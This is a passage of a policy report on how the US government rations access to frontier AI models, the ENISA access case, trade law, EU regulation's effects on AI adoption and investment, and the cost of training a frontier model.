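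The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for US legislators, pointed out in July that the order leaves "covered frontier model" undefined. Officials were to fill such gaps in a framework due by 1 August. They finished it on time but kept it private. An official told Axios for *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that the text being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Companies saw it at a White House meeting on 4 August. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia attended and that the companies present agreed to the arrangement.

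Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from leaks. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. It excludes open models, so foreign users can still download those without waiting in the queue. Axios could not establish whether foreign governments can be trusted partners. Its *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the EU declined to comment on the question and Britain did not reply. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unresolved whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments.

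The government had begun to influence releases before the framework existed. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes the company as saying that it did so at the government's request and had told the government who the partners were. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the restriction bad news because the company had planned an open launch. The administration was reported on 8 July to have given the go-ahead for a broad launch.

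Nine days later CNBC reported that the White House was taking over the job of choosing early users for both OpenAI and Anthropic. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), summarizing that report, states that partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak now need government approval. Quartz (2026), also following CNBC, describes a central role for Gold Eagle, a software-flaw clearinghouse that the White House had launched on 14 July. The White House replied that it does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that participation is "voluntary".

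Some evidence on this comes from a lawsuit by Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, which requested the AI testing framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, despite a September agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It still had to describe the records, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the list. One record is the framework, seven pages dated 31 July. Another 28 are messages sent to AI labs between 25 June and 17 September, identifying trusted partners cleared for early access. The government wants to keep the partners' names secret partly because they derive from confidential customer lists submitted to the Office of the National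 Cyber Director, a White House office.

These descriptions suggest that the labs proposed names and officials cleared them. If so, CNBC was broadly right that the government controls the lists, though the evidence points more to the cyber director's office than to Gold Eagle. The White House's reply could still be literally true, since clearing early users is different from approving a release. The first of these messages went out five weeks before the framework's date, so officials were clearing partners before the rules were final.

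No law requires a lab to take part in the framework, but a lab that refuses has to consider what happened to Anthropic in June. The law firm HSF Kramer calls the framework voluntary on its face but warns that the threat of sudden export controls makes staying out risky. The firm also reports that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the June suspension to allow it to collect users' citizenship and nationality, information it lacked when the order arrived.

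Critics of the secrecy come from both left and right. The Cato Institute (2026), which favours small government, argues that an unpublished framework violates the rule of law. The Center for American Progress, on the left, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate but wants disclosure and judicial review for any such restriction. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen groups have asked for publication. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) makes an argument close to the four tests, that companies cannot know why they were left off the list and that courts have no identifiable decision to review. By 6 November Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on whether the government may withhold the records.

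### What trade law promises

A foreign government might look to trade law for a firmer claim to access. The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) binds every member of the World Trade Organization, including the United States. It covers services supplied across a border, and WTO judges have applied it to services delivered over the internet, as in 2005, when Antigua won a case against American restrictions on online gambling. A model in Virginia that answers a question from Lisbon seems to be the same kind of supply.

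When the United States opened its market in computer services, it agreed to let foreign suppliers sell to Americans, but not to make American suppliers sell to foreigners. The WTO's agreement on goods has a general ban on export restrictions, but its agreement on services, GATS, has no equivalent. The GATS rule against favouring one country over another protects foreign services and their suppliers, so it does not help a Polish bank trying to buy an American model.

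A foreign company that sells to Americans has a better argument. Suppose a Dutch firm builds contract-review software on Fable 5 and sells it to law firms in New York. If Washington cut off the Dutch firm's access to the model but not its American competitors' access, the EU would argue on the Netherlands' behalf that the United States treats a foreign supplier worse than its own. The June order was a poor test of this argument because everyone lost the models at first. The four days when only listed American partners had Mythos 5 were closer to a real test.

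A government can answer even a good claim by invoking the security exception. Article XIV bis lets a member take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in three situations: supplying a military establishment, handling nuclear materials, and war or another emergency in international relations. In 2019, a WTO panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia decided that it could check whether such an emergency existed under the matching clause for goods. In 2022, panels rejected the United States' use of that clause to defend its steel and aluminium tariffs. The United States maintains that each country decides for itself what its security requires. It appealed, but the WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States has blocked the appointment of judges.

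The European Commission has complained that American controls discriminate. In January 2025 two of its members, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, objected that the Diffusion Rule restricted chip sales to "selected" EU states, and argued that Europe was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The GATS ban on arbitrary discrimination between similar countries is a condition on its general exceptions, such as those for public order and health. The security exception carries no such condition, so the complaint is legally weak, though it is politically reasonable.

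Only governments can bring a WTO case, so a company or a hospital can't. The US law that put the WTO agreements into effect also bars private parties from suing over them in American courts.

| Arrangement | Published rule | Defined holders | Notice with reasons | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing and Daybreak | No | No; each company chose | None owed | Only what a member's contract gives |
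| AI Diffusion Rule (rescinded) | Yes | Yes, by country | For companies refused a licence | Appeal within Commerce; little judicial review; none for a country's tier |
| Executive Order 14409 and its framework | Order yes, framework no | No; list withheld | None known | None; the order disclaims any right |
| GATS | Yes | Foreign suppliers, not foreign customers | Members must publish general measures | Cases between governments; appeals blocked |

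### The ENISA case

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, spent much of 2026 trying to get Mythos. In May, thirty members of the European Parliament from six political groups called for the agency to have access. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that a parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a hearing and the company declined, citing short notice. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, warned that once the EU's enforcement powers over AI models began in August, the Commission would ensure it received access if needed, according to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association.

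Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reports that Anthropic met the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May and told it that weekend that ENISA could join Glasswing. A source stressed in Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* that the two sides still had to agree on how ENISA would keep the model secure. An ENISA official confirmed that the agency had no active access yet, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*.

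A week after the June order, Constantin, relaying Bloomberg, reported that Cisco and the industrial-security company Dragos still had Mythos Preview while ENISA was cut off. ENISA is a European public agency with a mandate to defend networks, and the two American companies do similar work. Since ENISA had no working access at the start of the month, "cut off" probably means that the order blocked the access Anthropic had promised. Cisco and Dragos kept their access largely because the order named Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and they were using the older Preview.

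Lutnick withdrew the order on 30 June, but ENISA waited about ten more weeks. On 10 September, Regnier confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it, in a statement carried by The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). That was 101 days after news of the offer, and the order was in force for only 18 of those days.

Something else therefore caused most of the delay. Possible causes include the talks over secure access, for which Brussels shares responsibility, and clearance in Washington. The withheld messages about trusted partners cover the same months, but nobody outside the process knows whether ENISA appears in them. The Commission credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic and has not said whether its new legal powers, enforceable from 2 August, made any difference.

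OpenAI gave ENISA access more quickly than Anthropic did. ENISA had GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September, and already had GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to Newman (2026), in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*. An American developer could evidently serve an EU agency promptly under the same US government. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because it was sharing a model it had never put on general sale.

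While ENISA was seeking access, it had no rule to cite and nowhere to appeal. The access it eventually got to Mythos 5 did not extend to the next model. By September Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, and Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reports that ENISA still had no access to it.

### Risk and alignment

Security is a serious reason to ration access. A model that helps a hospital's defenders find security flaws can also help an attacker shut the hospital down. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, lists frozen payment networks and disabled telecommunications as other possible harms. If everyone gets such a model on the same day, attackers can start at once, while defenders still have to write, test and install fixes. Giving defenders access a few weeks early is a sensible response, though it means others have to wait.

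A limit that is really about risk should depend on what the model can do, what the user wants it for and how well the user can protect it. It should loosen once equally capable models are on general sale. Glasswing's defence-only condition and asking ENISA for secure arrangements both fit. The Diffusion Rule fits only in part. Smugglers did move chips to China through third countries, but the rule restricted Portugal more tightly than Spain, and it is hard to see why Portugal was a likelier route.

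The exemption of 26 June is more revealing because it covered the listed partners' foreign employees. A Danish engineer could use the model while working for a listed utility in Ohio but not while working for Denmark's grid operator, so the engineer's nationality was evidently not the danger. American officials can inspect and prosecute a company in Ohio more easily than one in Denmark, but a Danish regulator could do both under an agreement with Washington. An exemption based on risk would have allowed for such an agreement.

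Alignment with Washington and low risk often go together. An ally that enforces export controls and shares intelligence is a safer place for a dangerous model. That may be why Britain's AI Security Institute got early access to Mythos, though the institute's experience in testing models would explain it equally well. Alignment can also mean agreeing with Washington about tariffs or the regulation of American technology companies, which has nothing to do with hacking. No public evidence shows that officials have refused anyone a model on such grounds, but because the criteria are secret, outsiders could not distinguish such a refusal from any other.

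Some of the secrecy has a security rationale. Attackers could use a published benchmark to judge which models to steal, and a list of partners to work out where to look for them. Protect Democracy's suit seeks the procedure, the participants and the criteria for choosing them, but not the classified benchmark or thresholds. The government may have good reason to conceal which power companies have Mythos 5, but Denmark's grid operator still cannot find out whether a foreign organisation is allowed to apply.

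## What regulation does to dependence

European officials decide the terms on which anyone may sell AI in Europe, though they have no say in who appears on Washington's list of trusted partners. Three EU laws set most of the terms. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, limits what companies may do with personal data. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, to open their systems to rivals. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts duties on companies that supply or use AI.

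Critics say these laws deepen Europe's dependence on American models, while defenders see them as Europe's main source of influence over models it does not build. Under the earlier formula, a rule can raise or lower the loss from a cut-off. If a rule keeps an American assistant off European phones, Europeans lose nothing in a later cut-off, but only because they never had the assistant. If a rule makes AI cheaper to adopt, hospitals and banks will use more of it, and most of what they adopt will run on American models.

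### What the AI Act asks of developers

Anyone who supplies a general-purpose model in the EU must document how they trained and tested it, give technical information to companies that build on it, follow a policy for respecting EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider of such a model must also test it, including by simulated attack, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the weights from theft. Ten thousand H100 chips would perform 10^25 operations in 29 days at the speed assumed earlier for the Biden-era threshold.

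These duties have applied since August 2025. The law firm Orrick (2024) explains that the Commission alone enforces them, through its AI Office, while national authorities enforce most of the rest of the Act. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The copyright duty is mostly paperwork. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) calls it procedural in form because it produces documents suited to regulators rather than to the authors who might want to act on them. American developers have no equivalent duty, but they also have no statutory exception for training on protected works, and US courts have disagreed about whether such training is fair use. European developers therefore have more paperwork than American ones, but somewhat more legal certainty.

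The best-known estimates of compliance costs date from 2021 and concern a different part of the Act, the duties for high-risk systems such as software that screens job applicants. The Commission estimated that the supplier of an average system costing €170,000 would spend €6,000 to €7,000 on compliance and €3,000 to €7,500 on verification, adding 5 to 9% to the system's cost. A company with no quality-management system would also have to build one. The study behind the Commission's figures, led by the Brussels think tank CEPS, estimated that this would cost €193,000 to €330,000.

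The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank sceptical of technology regulation, used the same study to predict a cost of €31 billion to the European economy over five years. CEPS objected that the estimate applied the costs to all AI spending, although the Commission expected only 5 to 15% of applications to count as high-risk. If 10% did, the estimate would fall to about €3 billion.

None of these figures covers general-purpose models, so the following estimate is rough. A developer that employs 25 lawyers, testers and security staff for this work, at €200,000 each, spends €5 million a year. That is 0.5% of an annual budget of €1 billion, but 10% of a budget of €50 million. The smaller developer would spend less if its models stayed below the systemic-risk threshold and it could manage with fewer people. Fixed costs like these favour large companies, and the largest are American.

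Some provisions soften this. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from much of the documentation, again only if the model is below the threshold. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that adapts someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Nearly all companies that build applications on existing models therefore avoid those duties.

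European developers could avoid only some of this work by moving. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares American state laws with foreign ones and finds that they share core duties for frontier developers, including publishing a safety framework, assessing risks and taking measures against catastrophic harm. A French developer that wants customers in California would have to do much of the work anyway.

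Data-protection law can make developers' models less accurate as well as more expensive. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) criticises the view that a trained model threatens privacy about as much as publishing its training data would. Differential privacy, a common safeguard, adds random noise during training so that outsiders cannot tell whether the model learned from a particular person's record. When the protection is strong enough to be meaningful, it can lower accuracy by a two-digit percentage. EU law does not require differential privacy for every model, so this loss reflects a very cautious reading of the rules.

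### The Draghi report and the Digital Omnibus

In September 2024, Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank, made the most influential case against Europe's digital rules in a competitiveness report that the European Commission had requested. He counted around 100 technology-focused EU laws and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. He complained that member states apply the GDPR differently and that its limits on storing and processing data make it harder to assemble large training sets. Close to 30% of the companies founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 that reached a value of $1 billion had moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States.

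Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* illustrates the regulatory burden on a small company by working through the rules for AI used with students. The developer needs a risk-management system, data governance, logs, instructions for users and human oversight. The AI Act bans software that infers students' emotions to respond to their frustration. The GDPR makes it hard to justify collecting every click, and decisions that significantly affect a child need human review. Draghi later called for the EU to suspend implementation of the AI Act.

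The EU has delayed and loosened parts of its AI Act. The Act's first substantive amendment, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most high-risk duties were due to begin. According to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems will now start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, follow in August 2028. The amendment also eases requirements for some categories of business, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the amendment gives companies a broader legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, and the AI Office a larger enforcement role.

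National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against treating the amendment as a broad pause. Pearce, a lawyer at K&L Gates, points out that the duties for general-purpose models stay on schedule. A European company training a large model therefore gained almost nothing from the postponement.

The postponement mainly benefits companies in the application layer. A firm in Lyon that sells hiring software, for example, has sixteen more months to prepare and can spend the compliance money on engineers in the meantime. It probably rents its model from an American provider, so if the extra time helps it win customers, Europe will have a stronger software company but will probably also pay American providers more. *AI Access as a Geopolitical Risk* (2026), by the public-affairs consultancy APCO, lists regulatory simplification among the answers EU officials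 have proposed to dependence on foreign AI. The postponement may well be good for growth, but it does little to reduce dependence.

### Products that arrive late or never

European users have sometimes waited longer than Americans for the same model. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11% came to the EU later than to the United States or not at all, compared with 7% for the UK. Meta had the highest rate, at about 26% in the EU.

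GovAI's researchers attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. Data-protection law was the main obstacle, especially for training on personal data, and models that handle images, audio or video faced more difficulty than text models. The UK has nearly the same law, but the researchers think the EU fared worse because its regulators enforced it more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applies to language models. They found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused delays, but its rules for models applied for only the last ten months of the period and the Commission could not yet enforce them.

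These attributions are tentative because they rely on public sources, often the companies' own explanations, and a company has reasons to blame a law it dislikes. CEPA reported that many European policymakers suspected American firms of slowing their launches to make a political point, while the firms said they were only being prudent.

Some delays are better documented because a regulator had already intervened. Google released its Bard chatbot in the US and UK in March 2023 but withheld it from the EU until July, after Ireland's data-protection regulator said it had not received enough information about privacy. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks that spring after the national regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. Meta paused the European launch of its AI assistant in June 2024, when the Irish regulator asked it not to train on Europeans' public posts.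 It launched the assistant in March 2025 and began training on the posts two months later, once the regulator had reviewed added safeguards.

A licence that Meta wrote in 2024 did more harm to European developers than any of these delays. Llama 3.2 included open-weight models that could interpret images, and its licence gave people living in the EU and companies based there no rights to these models, except as end users of finished products. A company in Madrid therefore could not legally build an app on them, though a company in Texas could build the same app and sell it in Spain. Meta blamed the unpredictability of European regulation.

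The longest-running dispute concerns Apple and the DMA. *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (Stan, 2026) recounts that Apple's first AI features reached EU iPhones in April 2025, six months late. On 8 June 2026, Apple announced a new assistant, Siri AI, but said EU iPhones and iPads would not get it. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple says it believes the DMA would require it to let any rival assistant read messages, make purchases and control other apps as soon as Siri AI launched. It proposed giving rivals safe access to the same functions through an intermediary called Trusted System Agent, which it wanted to introduce over 18 months while Siri AI was already available.

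The Commission saw the 18 months as an exemption from the law. Its spokesman Regnier said that "absolutely nothing in the DMA prohibits Apple from introducing new products", according to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026). In his view, Apple's plan would have denied every other assistant an equal chance to win iPhone users. The European Commission states that the law does let gatekeepers take strictly necessary and proportionate measures to protect their systems, if they justify them.

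The law did not forbid the launch, as Regnier said, but it did prevent Apple from launching on the terms it wanted. Reuters' *EU says it held 'constructive' talks with Apple CEO Cook* reported on 1 July that the two sides had met. Lefebvre (2026), in *Siri AI en Europe*, still found no launch date on 18 August. Macs in the EU were to get Siri AI anyway, because the DMA's gatekeeper rules do not cover macOS.

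| Product | First release | EU release | Law at issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Bard | March 2023 | July 2023 | GDPR |
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | GDPR |
| Claude 3 Opus, web app | March 2024 | May 2024 | Unclear |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | April 2025 | DMA |
| OpenAI's Operator agent | January 2025 | March 2025 | Unclear |
| Meta's Muse agent | September 2026 | December 2026 | Unclear |
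| Siri AI on iPhones | Autumn 2026 (planned) | No date as of August 2026 | DMA |

A late launch in the EU can have causes other than EU rules. Faisal (2026), in *Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent Across the EU*, reports that Muse reached Britain only two weeks before the EU and more than two months after the United States. Rules that apply only in the EU can account for at most two weeks of that wait. Chen (2026), in *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely*, notes that Siri AI was unavailable in China as well as the EU.

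Most of these products are also applications, and Europeans who lack the application can often use a comparable model. Siri AI runs on Google's technology, according to Regnier, and Google has its own app. Delays for the best models have been small. GovAI found that the UK never waited for the top-ranked model. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, but European developers could use the model through the API on the same day as Americans. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies held a public release back from Europe. GovAI concludes that US national security measures may now be the greater barrier, and the June order supports that conclusion.

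Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, notes that the EU is reviewing its copyright rules for AI, and that applying them rigidly could make advanced models even harder to get. A separate proposal to make the data rules more workable for AI developers was still before the European Parliament in July. If GovAI is right about the causes, that proposal matters more for access to foreign models than the postponement of the high-risk duties.

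### What a large market can demand

A company that wants to sell to 450 million Europeans has to follow European rules, and may find it cheaper to follow them everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect in 2012. It depends on a large market, regulators able to enforce strict rules, and customers who can't easily move out of the regulators' reach. It also requires a product that is cheaper to make to one standard than to several.

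Frontier AI meets that last condition only in part. A developer trains a model once for the whole world, so a European rule about training data or safety testing also affects the version Americans use. But a developer can easily switch off a feature in one region, as Apple did with Siri AI. Rules on training should therefore spread further than rules on finished products.

The EU market is large enough to matter. OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* describes EU member states as among the company's top markets for subscribers, developers and businesses. It also announces that OpenAI intends to sign the EU's code of practice, a voluntary document that shows providers how to meet the Act's duties for AI models. Anthropic and Google also signed. Meta refused, but it must still meet the Act's duties.

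Evidence for a wider effect is mixed. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that model providers around the world still use the GDPR's vocabulary in their privacy policies. The AI Act had little visible effect on those policies, and only Mistral, a French developer, cited it. But privacy policies are a weak measure of the Act's influence, since its duties for models mostly concern testing and documentation. The common core of duties that CSIS found in other jurisdictions is a better sign of European influence, though it is uncertain who influenced whom, because some American labs had published safety frameworks before the Act became law.

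Formal acceptance of EU rules may also not change how models behave. Aithos, a Dutch nonprofit, tested twelve frontier models on more than 3,000 simulated tasks, chosen because doing the job could mean breaking the GDPR or the AI Act. The models complied with the law in 7% to 54% of cases, according to Digital Watch's *Aithos LARA reveals major AI compliance gaps under the EU AI Act*. Because of how the tasks were chosen, these rates do not describe ordinary use. *Major AI Models Consistently Break EU Regulations, Study Shows* (Chandler, 2026) reports that Mistral's model also broke EU law consistently, so buying European would not have solved the problem.

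Three articles of the AI Act give the Commission its power over model providers. Article 91 lets it demand a provider's technical documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that information is not enough, or if the Commission suspects a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model, with access through an API or other means, including source code. Under Article 93, it can ask the provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These are formally requests, but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one.

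The EU's procedure is more orderly than an is-informed letter. When the Commission demands information or access, it has to state the legal basis, the purpose and a deadline. The AI Office can hold talks with the provider first, and if the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding. A provider can challenge a fine in the EU's courts.

With these powers, the Commission can inspect a model, change the conditions of its sale or take it off the market, but it cannot make anyone supply one. No article obliges a provider to launch a model in Europe, keep it there or warn customers before withdrawing it. The Act's duties apply to models that a company makes available on the EU market. SpringLex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, an annotated copy of the law, defines this as supply for distribution or use there in the course of a commercial activity,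 whether paid or free. A lab therefore has no duties under the Act for a model it keeps out of Europe.

This limits what the Commission could have done about Mythos, despite Regnier's warning that it would secure access if needed. Article 92 might have supported a demand for access if Anthropic was already supplying Mythos in the EU, but only so that evaluators could assess the model. ENISA wanted to use Mythos for defence, which Article 92 does not provide for.

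A clash with American law would leave the Commission weaker still. Suppose the US Commerce Department again forbids a lab to serve foreigners, and the Commission demands access to the same model for an evaluation. The Commission could fine a lab with a turnover of €40 billion up to €1.2 billion for refusing, but defying the Commerce Department could bring criminal charges against the company in the United States. The lab would almost certainly obey the Commerce Department, and it could avoid further duties in Europe by no longer offering the model there.

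Withdrawing a model also hurts the people it is meant to protect. If the Commission removed a model that European banks used every day, the banks would suffer the same switching losses as in an American cut-off. The threat of withdrawal is therefore weak unless Europeans have a good alternative. Italy's regulator could act against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek with little disruption in January 2025, because it had become popular only days earlier and few Italians relied on it. Even after the regulator acted, anyone in Italy could still download the model's weights.

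The United States can also retaliate. In August 2025 President Trump threatened to impose tariffs on countries that have digital taxes or regulations, and to restrict exports of American technology and chips to them. A region that needs those chips has to weigh that threat before it enforces a rule against an American company. Dependence may therefore weaken regulation, which is at least as plausible as the view that regulation deepens dependence.

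European law can reduce dependence more directly by making it easier to switch providers. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets cloud customers leave a provider with at most two months' notice and bans switching fees from January 2027. It also promotes standard formats, which would help in an emergency. If the hospital group in the earlier example could move to another model in one month instead of three, its loss from a sudden cut-off would fall from $2.4 million to $800,000. The DMA could have a similar effect if it puts rival assistants, perhaps including a European one, on equal terms with Siri.

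### Whether the rules drive investment away

Most evidence on European rules and investment comes from the GDPR. It took effect across the EU on 25 May 2018, which let economists compare Europe before and after that date with the United States over the same months. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, 2018) makes this comparison for venture capital deals from July 2017 to September 2018. Relative to the United States, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6% and the average amount per deal by 39.6%.

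Their difference-in-differences method subtracts the American change from the European one. If deals fell from 100 to 90 a week in Europe while rising from 100 to 108 in the United States, the estimated effect would be minus 18 deals a week. This assumes that without the GDPR, Europe would have followed the American trend. But 2018 was a boom year for American venture capital, and any part of the boom with purely American causes would appear in the result as damage from the GDPR. The data also end four months after the law took effect, when some investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would behave.

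Later studies, with longer records, still found sizeable effects:

- Rebecca Janßen and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared after the GDPR, and the launch of new ones fell by half.
- Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg (2023) found that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% in the week after the law took effect. Google's share grew among those that remained.
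- Mert Demirer and colleagues (2024) used seven years of records from a large cloud company. European firms stored 26% less data than comparable American ones in response to the law, as if it had raised the cost of data by about 20%.

These findings describe companies before ChatGPT, and some apply to AI better than others. The finding on the cost of data is the most relevant, since developers train models on enormous amounts of text and images that include personal information. The shift towards Google also fits the worry that fixed compliance costs favour large foreign suppliers. The venture-capital result is a poorer guide because it averages over hundreds of small companies, while Europe's reliance on foreign frontier models depends on whether one or two developers can raise billions. The AI Act also has no single date to study like 25 May 2018, because its duties take effect in stages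 over several years.

The rival explanation is that Europe lacks money, cheap power and computing capacity, and would lack them under any rules. Sevenard and Cook (2026), in *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*, mainly blame these material conditions, including slow grid connections and uncompetitive salaries, though they also criticize regulation. They quote a July 2026 Commission action plan, which estimates that a European frontier capacity would take "hundreds of billions of euro", only part of it from public funds.

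Draghi's own report contains much of the evidence for this view. Investors in the EU raised 5% of the world's venture capital, compared with 52% in the United States and 40% in China. European industry paid two to three times the American price for electricity. No EU company worth more than €100 billion had been started from scratch in the previous fifty years. The GDPR is eight years old and the AI Act is two, so they can't have caused a gap that opened decades ago. They could, however, help keep it open.

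For large developers, expensive power can also add more to costs than compliance does. A cluster of 100,000 advanced chips that draws 140 megawatts uses about 1.2 million megawatt-hours a year. If European power costs €50 more per megawatt-hour, the operator pays an extra €61 million annually, twelve times the €5 million for the hypothetical compliance team. Both sums are small beside the chips, which cost several billion. Compliance is the larger burden for a start-up with €2 million and a product that counts as high-risk. It rents its computing power by the hour, and a €200,000 quality-management system would take a tenth of its funds.

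Regulation is probably a minor reason why Europe has so few frontier developers, but a more serious problem for small companies that build on other people's models. Regulation and fragmentation also overlap as explanations, because some of Europe's fragmentation is itself regulatory. Financier Worldwide's *GDPR enforcement* describes wide differences in how national authorities apply the same regulation to AI. A start-up that expands from Estonia to Spain may meet a new interpretation of a law it already follows. Draghi's complaint was partly about this inconsistency. One consistent set of rules would fix it, and those rules could be as strict as the present ones.

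Better evidence would come from comparisons in which either regulation or electricity prices vary while the other stays the same. Sweden and Germany are both subject to the AI Act and the GDPR, but electricity is much cheaper in Sweden. If companies strongly preferred to build data centres in Sweden, that would show how much energy matters under identical rules. Britain has expensive electricity but no AI Act, so comparing it with EU countries where electricity is also expensive would help show the effect of regulation. Developers might also show that the rules affect their decisions if they trained models using just under the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations, as companies sometimes stay just below the size at which a labour law begins to apply.

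The Digital Omnibus provides another test of whether the high-risk duties deter investors, because it postponed those duties for hiring and credit-scoring software but changed little for translation or coding tools. If the duties were deterring investors, investment should now return to European hiring and credit-scoring companies faster than to European translation and coding companies, and faster than to British hiring and credit-scoring companies. The effect may be hard to detect, because the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, eight months before it became law, so investors could act early. They also know that the duties will take effect in December 2027.

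## What it costs to build a frontier model at home

Estimates of what it would cost a country to build its own frontier model range from about a hundred million dollars to hundreds of billions. Both figures can be right because they cover different things. The low one is for a single training run, the computation that produces a model's weights. The high one is for staying at the frontier, which requires producing a better model every few months and paying for the research behind each one.

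### One training run

A run of 10^26 arithmetic operations, the threshold in the Biden-era export rule, is a convenient size to price. On paper, an Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations a second. In a large cluster, chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they reach 40% of that speed. The run then needs

10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds,

or about 69 million chip-hours. A cluster of 100,000 chips would finish in 29 days. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $140 million.

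The $2 price is an assumption, but it seems reasonable given the cost of owning chips. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. On that basis, a 140-megawatt cluster of 100,000 chips would cost $5.3 billion to build. If the owner kept it busy for four years, each chip-hour would cost about $1.70 before interest.

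Renting can cost much more. Clawdbytes (2026), summarising work by Epoch AI, reports that Anthropic agreed to pay Elon Musk's xAI up to $15 billion a year for the Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s. If the whole sum were for Colossus 1, the price would be $5.70 per H100-hour. This is an upper limit because the deal also includes chips in Colossus 2.

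| Operations | Share of paper speed | Price per chip-hour | Days on 100,000 chips | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 40% | $2 | 29 | $140 million |
| 10^26 | 30% | $2 | 39 | $185 million |
| 10^26 | 40% | $5.70 | 29 | $400 million |
| 3 × 10^26 | 40% | $2 | 87 | $420 million |
| 3 × 10^26 | 30% | $5.70 | 116 | $1.6 billion |

A newcomer probably couldn't rent 100,000 chips for a month at the rates charged on long contracts. Even Anthropic pays extra for short-term capacity. Sacra, an investment research firm, reports that Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term capacity in the third quarter of 2026 and attributed a fall in its margins mainly to the higher cost. A state could instead use chips it already has. Germany's JUPITER supercomputer, with about 24,000 chips of the H100's generation, could complete the run in four months if it ran nothing else.

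### What Anthropic disclosed in December

Most of Anthropic's recent training runs have been smaller than this example. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He added that outsiders had typically overestimated the company's training compute.

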